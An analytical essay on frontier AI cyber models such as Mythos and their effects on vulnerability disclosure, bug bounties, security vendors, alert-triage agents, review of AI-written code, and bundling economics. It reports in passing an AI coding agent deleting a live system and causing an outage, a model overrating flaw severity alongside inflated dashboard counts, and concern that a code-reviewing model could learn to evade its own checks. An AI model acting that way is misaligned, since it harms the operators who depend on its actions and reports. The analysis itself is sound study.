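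Money could also explain Mosk's estimate. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that Mythos was clearly a big advance in writing exploits but less clearly one in finding flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent $100 million running them. Epoch AI's best example is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability there, and the lead maintainer saw no advance over the earlier tools. Mosk's estimate is best read as the effect of joining the programme, with its credits and attention, rather than of switching from one model to another.

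Changes in China's disclosure rules could also distort the comparison with Chinese vendors. Since 2021 China has required vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has restricted what researchers may publish or send abroad. If officials had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison. Mosk looked for signs of this and found the opposite. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch (62 a month, up from 46), and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. However, VulDB, an independent body that issues many of the CVE numbers for Chinese products, issued far fewer from May to July, which would have inflated the estimate somewhat in those months. Public data also cannot show flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

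Mosk's second comparison group consists of 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel, Fortinet and five banks, so it avoids the Chinese rules. Relative to these firms, the increase was only about 40%, and this estimate is less certain. Part of the gap between the two estimates is due to timing. The second comparison stops in May, before the expansion could give any of the 26 firms access. The early rise relative to Chinese firms was also modest, at 27% and then 68% above February's level in the first two months.

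The second group also included at least one firm that had used Mythos. Cloudflare is one of the 26, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, describes Cloudflare's results with the model. Other members of the group may have been among the 40 unnamed organizations. Any such overlap would make the effect look smaller than it was. The comparison group for the 120% figure is less affected by this problem, but the one for the 40% figure is more similar to the selected firms. The evidence is consistent with a true effect that was between the two figures in the first months and grew over the summer.

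### Flaws found, published and fixed

Epoch AI (2026) tracked high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organizations and found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Mythos was about 490. This increase is consistent with Mosk's result, but Epoch AI adds together firms that Mosk compares with each other, so its count doesn't measure the differences between them. The total includes Microsoft and Google as well as Oracle and Adobe. Oracle was not a named launch partner, yet its monthly disclosures rose from 28 before the launch to more than 700 from June to September, according to Mosk's appendix.

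Anthropic's count is much larger than either. By 22 May, it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, at all levels of severity. Delay explains some of the difference, since the industry usually gives a vendor up to 90 days to prepare a fix before publishing a flaw. But many flaws never receive a CVE. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos, 400 of them serious by its own count, while Mosk's appendix lists no Cloudflare vulnerabilities for April and May and about one a month over the summer. A company that runs its own service can often repair it without telling anyone. Disclosures are therefore a poor measure of how many flaws a firm found, and even less reliable for estimating how many remain.

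Finding more flaws could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. Mosk tested this with records from the Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme that notes when it reported each flaw and when the vendor shipped a fix. Glasswing vendors did not slow down relative to other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that package Linux for users also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day. However, these records include only flaws that were fixed and published, so a vendor with a large private backlog of unfixed flaws could still look prompt.

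Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, shows how long such a queue can get. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found there:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
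| Patched | 629 |

Over 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review, so some are probably wrong. Maintainers had patched only about an eighth of what Anthropic had reported, and by May some had asked it to slow down. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims.

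Anthropic has published more since, and the details suggest that its figures should be discounted somewhat. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which tracks exploited vulnerabilities, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches when its detailed ledger listed 202. In November Anthropic lowered some totals after discovering that many reports were duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

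A patch protects only the customers who install it. If the insurer runs last year's version of a database program, attackers can use the vendor's disclosure to find the flaw, and the insurer remains vulnerable until it installs the patch. Mosk has no data on whether customers installed the patches.

### Exploitation after disclosure

More disclosures could therefore have meant more attacks. Mosk checked whether anyone had reported real attacks on each flaw within a fixed period after publication. The Chinese group had too few exploited flaws for some comparisons, so the results for the 26 large firms are more informative here.

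| Outcome for the Glasswing firms | Against Chinese firms | Against the 26 large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | down 0.9 points from 1.4% | down 0.6 points from 1.6% (not significant) |
| Share exploited within three months | down 0.8 points from 1.7% (not significant) | down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already under attack at publication | down 0.8 points from 1.2% | down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
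| Number exploited within three months | too few cases | no significant change |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms, while the number exploited did not detectably change. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.9%. In April and May, the firms disclosed about 675 a month, and attackers still exploited about 6.5 of them, or just under 1%. The hundreds of additional flaws were ones that attackers were not using, so the lower share did not mean that anyone was safer from the six or seven they exploited.

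The fall in the zero-day share has the same explanation. Vendors learn of many zero-days because someone notices an attack, but flaws found by scanning code have usually not been used in one. Adding a large batch of scanned flaws therefore lowers the zero-day share almost automatically. If Mythos were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should eventually fall too. That number had not fallen measurably, but the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had probably developed most of the 2026 ones before the launch.

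The estimate for the number of exploited flaws is also very imprecise. Mosk's standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of nearly 40% over the three-month window. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive but not established.

Broader counts also show disclosures rising faster than exploitation. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) reports that new CVEs rose 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while newly exploited vulnerabilities rose 10%. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in earlier years. Of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. The security vendor Rapid7 (2026) found that disclosures of serious vulnerabilities doubled in a year to 8,539 in the second quarter,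 with newly exploited vulnerabilities up 8% to 40. These counts are not fully independent of Mosk's, which draws on VulnCheck's catalogue. However, Garrity also found that the median time from publication to known exploitation, among exploited flaws, fell from 120 days to 80. Most attackers in this period also lacked a model as strong as Mythos, so the counts provide little evidence about what happens once they have one.

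### Outside researchers and bounty money

Mosk's study measures security output and outside research, but not security vendors' sales or the 13 firms' spending on security products. If a firm doubled its disclosures with Mythos, the data would not show whether it had renewed or cancelled its scanner licences. The study is directly relevant to one kind of replacement, though, because large companies also buy vulnerabilities from outside researchers.

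Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw published in 2024. They had no access to Mythos, but those who searched the Glasswing firms' code now competed with internal teams that had it. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers with no such history. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Their chance of reporting any flaw in a given month did not change. Mosk concludes that the researchers stayed in the market but moved their search to code that the model had not reached.

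If that is right, a customer with a frontier model can use it to replace outside labour on its own code, and the displaced workers find other customers. This would do those workers fairly little harm while only some firms have the model. It might do much more once most firms have it, since there would be less unsearched code to move to. Researchers who had worked on other non-Chinese code showed no decline after the June expansion, but it reached only part of the code they searched.

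The 57% estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 7% to 80%. The most exposed researchers were also already moving away from the Glasswing firms' code during 2025, so some of the decline may have had nothing to do with Mythos. The effect is small in absolute terms because most researchers rarely report flaws. Among the 981 researchers whose 2024 finds were mostly in the Glasswing firms' code, each person lost roughly one report every two years, which adds up to about 40 a month for the whole group. By then, outsiders of all kinds were reporting around 700 flaws a month to those firms.

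Outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled after the launch, mostly because of people who had no credited finds in 2024. Many of them presumably had help from public AI models, and they may have found some of the flaws that established researchers would otherwise have reported. If so, those researchers were competing with other outsiders using AI tools as well as with the firms' own teams.

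Credits are not income, and payments for bug reports were changing at the same time. Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, according to *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026). The year before, it paid about $17 million to 344 researchers, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*. The average payment per researcher therefore fell from about $49,000 to $36,000, although Microsoft also widened the range of bugs that qualify, and most of the latest bounty year came before the launch. Apple capped the number of reports each researcher can file after AI-assisted finds overwhelmed its reviewers. Google cut rewards for techniques that AI has made routine and raised them for difficult exploits. It still expected its total payouts in 2026 to exceed the previous year's record of $17.1 million, according to ThaiCERT's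 *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

All three companies had Mythos, and at least two were spending more on outside researchers or expected to. So far, the price of ordinary bugs seems to be falling, but customers don't seem to be abandoning the people who find them. Intel, one of Mosk's 26 comparison firms, went further and stopped paying for reported vulnerabilities in September, according to *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* ("AI has destroyed bug bounties. Even Intel has stopped paying for discovered vulnerabilities"; Antipov, 2026). Even in Intel's case, AI developers have absorbed the money only if the company now pays one of them to search for vulnerabilities.

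## What security products do that a code-scanning agent does not

A code scanner looks for flaws in a program, but many intruders can get in without exploiting one. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Runtime security products, which watch or control systems while they operate, can catch intruders who don't exploit a flaw in the code.

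### A break-in with a valid password

A thief could still steal the insurer's claims database after an agent has repaired the claims page, even if the rest of the insurer's code is sound. Suppose a claims handler follows a link in an email and types a password into a fake login page. The thief logs in with it, and the handler approves the second identity check out of habit. The thief then opens a remote session on the handler's laptop and collects the passwords saved there, including an administrator's. The thief uses the administrator's password to copy the database to a rented server abroad.

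| Step | What could record it | What could block it | What a model with only the source code would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handler enters the password on a fake page | Email filter, web filter | Either one, if it recognizes the message or the site | The email and the fake page, which aren't in the repository |
| The thief logs in from a new device | Identity product | Identity product, by refusing unknown devices | That this handler has never used this device |
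| The thief runs a password-collecting program on the laptop | Endpoint product | Endpoint product, by killing the process | A program that the insurer didn't write |
| The thief connects to the database server as an administrator | Identity, endpoint and network products | Identity product, by demanding more proof; an internal firewall | That administrators don't normally connect from a claims handler's laptop |
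| The thief copies the database out | Firewall, cloud security tool | Firewall, by cutting the connection | The size and destination of the transfer |
| An analyst links the five events | Central log analysis | The analyst, by suspending accounts and isolating the laptop | All of the evidence |

A model could probably understand everything in the last column if it had the records. Given the insurer's login history, laptop telemetry and firewall logs, it might link the events faster than a tired analyst. A code-scanning agent misses the break-in because it has no sensors to collect those records, and it couldn't stop the thief because it controls neither the login page nor the laptop.

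Rapid7's *Claude Code Security and the AI Market Reaction* (2026) makes the same distinction between checking code before release and monitoring behaviour afterwards. Rapid7 sells monitoring, so it has an interest in the distinction, but OpenAI's own practice supports it. OpenAI's *The Defense Factory* describes five stages of automated defence (listing systems, finding flaws, reproducing them, assigning owners and repairing the code), none of which includes monitoring for an intruder with a valid password.

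To replace runtime products, a frontier developer would need telemetry, a position from which to block attacks, contracts that customers accept, and people or software to respond at any hour. It could build each of these, buy a company that has it, or work through a vendor that does.

### Telemetry from many customers

The insurer's own records show what is unusual there, but an endpoint vendor's records from thousands of companies also show what attackers are doing elsewhere. If the vendor finds the password-collecting program at one customer on Monday, it can block the program at all the others that afternoon. Pooled records also help with false alarms, because a remote-access tool that looks alarming at one company may be routine at a thousand others.

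An AI developer can get the insurer's own records fairly easily, since the insurer can let an agent search its log system. The developer can't get other companies' records that way. To build a pool of records comparable to an established vendor's, it would have to persuade thousands of companies to install a new sensor before the pool was worth much to any of them. Buying a vendor would be quicker but expensive. Google has already bought Wiz and Mandiant.

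OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists security vendors that have built the company's cyber models into their products. Proofpoint's analyst agent applies the models to Proofpoint's security data, and Permiso, which belongs to Okta, applies them to records of how software behaves while it runs. OpenAI earns money from this use of its models without acquiring a telemetry business of its own.

Two developments could weaken the vendors' advantage. AI developers can watch for attackers among their own users, which gives them information that security vendors lack, although the NCSC says current attackers rely heavily on open models and illegal resellers. The NCSC also plans a national "Cyber Shield", in which agents controlled by separate organizations would share information about attacks in real time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield”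 for Defense*. If it works, newcomers might get some of the benefit of pooled telemetry without first winning customers. For now, telemetry is probably the hardest of the four assets to build from nothing, though it is a much weaker barrier to a developer that only wants to supply the model.

### Software that can block an action

A security product can kill a process on the handler's laptop only if it is already running there with high privileges, and it can refuse the thief's login only if it sits between the thief and the account. It must also decide quickly. A firewall handles too many connections to consult a large language model about each one, so ordinary software has to do most of the blocking, while a model sets the rules or judges doubtful cases. Cloudflare divides the work roughly this way. According to OpenAI's partner list, OpenAI's models help analyse live traffic, propose patches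 and plan temporary protections, while Cloudflare runs the network where those protections take effect.

Anthropic and OpenAI have the engineers to build an endpoint product, and their coding agents already run commands on programmers' machines. But the claims handler has no coding agent, and the insurer would need a good reason to give a second company deep access to every laptop. An agent can also block activity without its own endpoint product by sending instructions to products already in place, such as by asking the identity system to suspend an account. This works as long as the identity vendor allows it.

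Customers may also hesitate to let any AI agent act alone. Forrester cites a *Financial Times* report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating a live system. Amazon blamed excessive permissions, but an agent that responds to intrusions needs extensive permissions to be useful. OpenAI repeatedly mentions human approval of the final step when describing its partners' products.

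This caution is one reason for the NCSC's view, in *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, summarizes the post's examples: finding the budget to replace an old server, agreeing a time to install patches, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. An attacker needs none of these permissions. The same obstacles also slow security vendors, but a vendor whose software already runs on the insurer's laptops has overcome some of them, while a newcomer would have to make its case from the beginning. The blocking barrier therefore remains high even for a developer with a better model.

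### Contracts, certification and liability

Forrester advises companies to put AI security tools through their full supplier checks, including where data is stored, how long the supplier keeps code and prompts, and how reliable the agent is. Companies must also decide who may run autonomous agents and what audit trail the agents must leave. Large AI developers have been through many such checks to sell their ordinary business products. A new endpoint or identity product would need its own review, but that mainly takes time and money, and an acquisition could save both.

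Liability is a harder problem for AI developers. If an agent locks every claims handler out for a day, or dismisses the alert that would have exposed the thief, the insurer will want to know who pays. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* has people review consequential changes, which leaves much of the responsibility with the organization using the agents. A developer could offer a guarantee, as any supplier could, but it would then have to pay for rare and very expensive mistakes. It can avoid most of this liability by working through a security vendor, which signs the contract with the customer. Liability is likely to delay a determined developer rather than keep it out, unless a customer insists on compensation that the developer won't offer.

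### A response within a guaranteed time

Managed detection and response firms promise that someone will investigate within an agreed time, day or night, and the insurer can hold them to it. An AI developer could offer this service by hiring its own analysts or buying one of these firms. OpenAI relies on partners. In its managed-service arrangement, the partner's trained staff remain "hands-on-keyboard" and the customer receives the result. SentinelOne, for example, uses OpenAI's models to help its experts analyse malicious software and signs of a break-in.

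Of the four barriers, this one depends most directly on how good the models are. A night shift becomes cheaper if a model can do most of its work, while better reasoning doesn't make telemetry easier to collect. Models would probably take over alert triage first.

### How well models sort alerts

The best evidence that AI helps with triage comes from a randomized trial at Microsoft, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. A second received a queue that put an AI agent's suspected attacks first and included its verdicts and reasons. A third received the same ordering but didn't know that an AI had produced it.

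In Microsoft's product, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts normally see only the rest. Bono calculated that this would let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure is for an agent that makes no mistakes, and this one made none on the 93 emails from which Bono drew the queues. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the gain was about threefold. Roughly four-fifths of the gain came from not reading the emails the agent had closed.

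Bono also inserted false verdicts to see whether analysts would catch them. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working alone. Bono concludes that there is little point in having people check the emails the agent clears. The result also means that human review protects customers less than they might expect from missed attacks, which would let the thief carry on.

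*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, based on the work of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that handles a company's alerts. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity through a working log system and gave an agent 1,247 of the resulting alerts, one at a time. An attack in the recording had caused 225 of them. For each alert, the agent had to search the logs itself and then either dismiss the alert or pass it to a human.

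Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organizing an agent's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Each missed at least 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts, or about 91. Often an agent searched for related activity, found nothing and concluded that the alert was harmless, although it might have searched for the wrong thing. In four of the five designs, the agent dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record.

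The team then built a system in which one agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge can order more searches, and it requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for sending it to an analyst. The system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the simpler designs sent between 8.5% and 14.0%. Since about 18% of the alerts were attacks, most of the extra work was necessary.

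The improvement may be smaller elsewhere, because the team designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from noisy scanning of websites. The sample included 433 successful logins to a mail server, all harmless, so it barely tested whether an agent would recognize an attacker using a stolen password. *REFINE* (2026) argues that companies' criteria for which alerts deserve attention keep changing, and cites research in which analysts used language models mainly to understand alerts rather than to decide what to do with them.

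Both studies suggest that models can take over a good part of triage, but not that Anthropic or OpenAI would collect the revenue. Microsoft built its agent into its own email security product, where it already had the data and the ability to act. In Tsegai and colleagues' three-part system, Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model that anyone can download and run, performed almost as well as GPT-4.1. If that holds for harder attacks, a monitoring firm could automate much of its night shift without paying a frontier developer.

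### What the December network test measured

Attackers' models have meanwhile become much stronger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tests them on simulated company networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The network had stronger security controls than the one AISI used in April, and its designers had not planted a way in. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test.

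No security team was watching the network, however, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took more than five hours. On a monitored network, a burst of failed logins in the first hour might have led an analyst to cut the intruder off, or the model might have moved more quietly and escaped notice. AISI had acknowledged in an earlier report that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alerts. The December result is good evidence that attacks are becoming cheaper and more capable, which gives companies a reason to improve their defences. But it can't show how much a detection product would have helped, so it supports neither vendors' claims that runtime products are now essential nor the view that AI has made them useless.

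### Who should check code that a model wrote

Security vendors can also offer independence, which matters even in code scanning, where they are most exposed to competition from AI developers. Claude writes much of the code that Claude Security may later inspect, and OpenAI's Codex both writes and reviews code. If a model left the ownership check out of the claims page because it didn't recognize that claims were private, the same model might overlook the omission when it reviewed the page. *The End of Code Review* (2026) raises the problem of shared blind spots, although it favours replacing human reviewers with agents. It proposes requiring several independent agents, possibly running on different models, to agree before the code goes into use.

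An AI developer's commercial interests could either weaken or strengthen its incentive to build an effective scanner. Finding many serious flaws in code written by the developer's own model would make that model look bad. But Forrester argues that Anthropic released its scanner because distrust of AI-written code was holding back Claude Code, which would give Anthropic good reason to make the scanner effective.

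In one set of tests in *SecReason* (2026), 13.2% to 35.6% of the working programs that models wrote failed a security check. Models recognize many of their own mistakes when asked. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave five models 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical checking tool had shown to be vulnerable. The models identified 70, or 79%, with individual scores from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. But every sample was vulnerable, so a model that called all code unsafe would also have scored 100%. The models were also fairly old, and Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the checking tool.

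*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's evidence from real use of Codex, whose writer and reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. Programmers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex-written changes, compared with 53% for human-written ones. The reviewer also found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code than in people's code. Neither measure counts flaws that nobody has found. The team regards the reviewer as similarly effective on both kinds of code, but is watching for signs that the model has learned to evade its own checks. The differences are consistent with the writer and reviewer sharing blind spots, though they could also arise because people give Codex different kinds of work.

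A direct comparison of reviewers provides some support for using a second model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 64 of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. On the programs alone, the original model scored higher than any outside model. However, it had also planted the errors, and a model can probably recognize errors it planted on purpose more easily than ones it made unknowingly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model overlooks its own unintentional errors.

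Separate runs of one model can still be useful. In the alert study by Tsegai and colleagues, an agent that reviewed its own verdict within the same session corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. A separate judge running on the same model corrected 31 wrong verdicts and made no correct ones wrong. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar arrangement for code, used in a month-long pilot across nine public bodies. One team passed each repository through six agent stages, each of which challenged the one before, and a person checked the results. One agent downgraded a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. The whole pilot produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, but it didn't compare this chain with a single review, so the benefit of the extra stages is unknown.

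Fresh sessions seem to remove one source of error, a model's attachment to a conclusion it has already reached. They can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and misleading text hidden in the code could fool every copy of the model. An insurer that wants protection against these failures needs a different system to check its most sensitive code, but it could use another AI developer's product instead of a security vendor's, such as Codex Security to check what Claude wrote, or the reverse. The need for independent checks is therefore a stronger argument against relying on one AI developer for everything than for buying from today's scanning companies.

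## Why a bundled security feature can displace a better separate product

Bundling means selling several products together, often without charging separately for one of them. A customer whose coding assistant already includes a security agent may decide that a separate scanner isn't worth the money, even if the scanner is better. A specialist competing with a bundle can charge only for the difference between its product and the one the customer already has.

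### The most a specialist can charge

Suppose a specialist's scanner is worth $100,000 a year to the insurer, and the scanner bundled with its coding assistant is worth $80,000. The assistant's developer charges $10,000 for the computing the scans use. Connecting the specialist's scanner to the insurer's systems costs $5,000.

With the bundled scanner, the insurer is left with 80 − 10 = 70. With the specialist's scanner at price P, it is left with 100 − 5 − P. It will choose the specialist only if that is at least 70, so P can't exceed 25. In general:

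*highest price = specialist's value − bundled tool's value + bundled tool's usage fee − integration cost*

If the bundled tool improves from 80 to 95, the limit falls from 25 to 10. The specialist's scanner is still better, but an improvement of less than a fifth in its rival cuts the most the specialist can charge by 60%. If the developer also waives the usage fee, the limit falls to zero. Anthropic's temporary free-use credits lower the limit for eligible customers.

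A specialist has to pay its engineers no matter how few customers it has. With 1,000 customers like this one, it could collect 25,000 a year before the improvement and 10,000 after. If keeping the scanner up to date costs 15,000 a year, the specialist has to close or find other revenue.

The formula applies to a new customer choosing one tool or the other. An existing customer has already spent the 5 on integration and might have to spend about as much to set up the bundled tool, which would raise the original limit from 25 to 35. Some customers would run both scanners because different tools miss different flaws. If the pair were worth 115, the specialist could charge 115 − 95 − 5 = 15 even after the bundled tool improved. This calculation omits the usage fee because the insurer pays it either way.

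Not all the revenue that a specialist loses goes to the AI developer. If the specialist cuts its price from 25 to 10 to keep the insurer, the insurer saves 15 and the developer gets nothing, so there is no absorption. If the insurer switches instead, there is absorption by replacement, but the developer collects only the usage fee of 10, part of which pays for computing.

### Entering through customers the platform already has

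In platform envelopment, a firm enters another firm's market by adding the rival product's function to a platform that customers already use. *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2007) introduced the idea to explain how a newcomer can beat an established firm without a better product. Its main example is RealNetworks, which had more than 90% of the market for streaming media software in 1998. RealNetworks gave its player away and charged broadcasters for the server software. Microsoft included its own player in Windows and its server software in Windows NT at no extra charge. Microsoft's versions offered no major improvement, but nearly everyone who used RealNetworks' software also used Windows, and RealNetworks rapidly lost share.

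A simple model shows how much of this effect comes from the bundle alone. Two firms each have a monopoly, one in a platform and the other in the target product. Customers' valuations of each product are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and the two valuations are unrelated. Each firm does best by charging half the maximum, which half of all potential customers will pay. The platform's owner then starts selling the platform only with a copy of the target product, at the sum of the two old prices. The target firm keeps only buyers who value the platform below its old price, so its sales fall from a half to a quarter of potential customers, even though the copy is neither better nor cheaper than the original. Cutting its price helps the target firm less than usual, because customers who want the platform get the copy anyway.

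This result depends on pure bundling, in which customers can't buy the platform by itself. Under mixed bundling they can, so someone who likes both the platform and the target's product can buy the two separately. Anthropic and OpenAI are currently closer to mixed bundling, since a company can pay for Claude without using Claude Security.

Coding assistants and code scanners are complements, products that people use together. For complements, Eisenmann and colleagues expect envelopment to work mainly when their users overlap. The overlap in code scanning is probably large, because any company that needs a scanner employs programmers, and many programmers already use an assistant. It is much smaller in endpoint protection, which has to cover every employee's laptop, not just the programmers'. Microsoft has that overlap through Windows, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't.

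Bundling does more damage to a competing product that gets worse as it loses customers. Endpoint security products have this weakness to some extent, because a vendor with fewer customers collects telemetry on fewer attacks. A code scanner's quality depends less on its other customers. AI developers can therefore enter code scanning fairly easily, but existing scanners also lose less quality when customers switch.

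In a 2010 revision of their paper, Eisenmann and colleagues also judged the outcomes of 42 envelopment attempts. The attacker largely or fully displaced its target in four. In 30, it entered successfully but the target kept its position, as Symantec did after Microsoft added a malware-removal tool to Windows. The other eight had failed or were going badly. They collected these cases to develop their theory rather than to estimate success rates, and some surviving targets, such as AOL's instant messenger, later disappeared. Still, the cases help balance the RealNetworks story, because successful entry usually left the older firm in business for at least some years.

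A targeted security vendor with several products could also retaliate by adding an AI scanner to its own bundle. Eisenmann and colleagues note that competition between bundles can be exceptionally fierce. The threat of such competition may deter a company from bundling when its target has the skills to enter its market. Few security vendors could train a frontier model, so Anthropic and OpenAI have less to fear from retaliation.

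### The argument that tying gains nothing

Tying means selling one product on condition that the customer also takes another. American courts long treated it harshly, on the theory that a monopolist could use it to take over a second market. Economists of the Chicago school objected that a monopolist would gain nothing by doing so.

*Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) quotes an example from Richard Posner, one of the critics. A customer will pay up to $1 for a unit of computation, which takes one second of computer time and ten punch cards. Cards cost 1 cent each on the open market, so a computer monopolist can charge 90 cents for the second. If it makes customers buy its own cards at 10 cents each, ten cards cost the full dollar and it has to give the computer time away. It then earns 90 cents after paying 10 cents for the cards, the same as before.

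If scanners were like punch cards, the same reasoning would apply to a coding assistant, and a customer who had to take an overpriced scanner would pay correspondingly less for the assistant. Whinston replies that this argument assumes a competitive market for the tied product, with unit costs that are the same at any scale. In such a market, sellers of punch cards earn no profit that tying could take away. Where a few firms have high fixed costs, tying can take enough sales from a rival to force it to close, leaving the monopolist with less competition. This could happen to the specialist with 15,000 of fixed costs.

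In Whinston's basic model, tying is profitable only if the monopolist commits to it. Once the firm can sell the assistant only with the scanner, every lost scanner sale is also a lost assistant sale, so it prices the bundle aggressively. A rival that expects this may leave the market. If the firm could return to separate sales at any time, its threat to price aggressively would not be credible. The firm would commit itself by building the scanner so deeply into the assistant that nobody can buy one without the other, but not by offering free credits for two months. Tying can be profitable without commitment when customers differ in how much they value the monopolized product or, as Choi, Jeon and Whinston (2024) show in *Tying with Network Effects*, when the tied product becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

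Posner's conclusion holds despite high fixed costs in one important case, when nobody can use the tied product without the monopolist's product. The monopolist then benefits from strong competition among suppliers of the tied product. If scanners worked only with the developer's assistant, for example, good, cheap scanners would let the developer charge more for the assistant. But the insurer can also scan code that its staff wrote by hand or that another company's assistant wrote, so a developer could profit from weakening the specialists that serve those uses.

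The scanner market therefore meets several of Whinston's conditions, but the market for assistants fits the theory poorly. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a monopoly, and most of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI early this year. A company that disliked one developer's tie could use the other's assistant. Whinston also finds that tying fails to exclude a rival if enough customers for the tied product place a low value on the monopolist's main product. Even where tying does exclude a rival, its effect on total welfare could go either way. (A developer that supplies the specialist's model could also weaken it through foreclosure, by raising the price of the model or restricting access.)

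### Two customers and one price

Even Chicago economists accepted that tying could pay as a form of price discrimination, which means collecting more from customers who value a product more. This works whether or not a rival closes. Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant and a scanner to two companies:

| | Value of the assistant | Value of the scanner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software start-up | 90 | 30 | 120 |
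| Bank | 40 | 80 | 120 |

If the developer sells the products separately, its best price for the assistant is 90, which only the start-up will pay. At 40, both companies would buy it, but the developer would earn only 80. The best price for the scanner is 80, which only the bank will pay. The developer therefore earns 170 from separate sales. If it instead sells the two as a bundle for 120, both companies buy and it earns 240.

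The bundle earns so much because the two companies value each product differently but put the same total value on the pair. If the start-up valued the assistant at 90 and the scanner at 80, and the bank valued them at 40 and 30, the bundle would earn 170, the same as selling the products separately. Real customers may be closer to this second case, since a company that writes a lot of code probably wants both products. For this reason, Eisenmann and colleagues expect little gain from price discrimination when the bundled products are complements.

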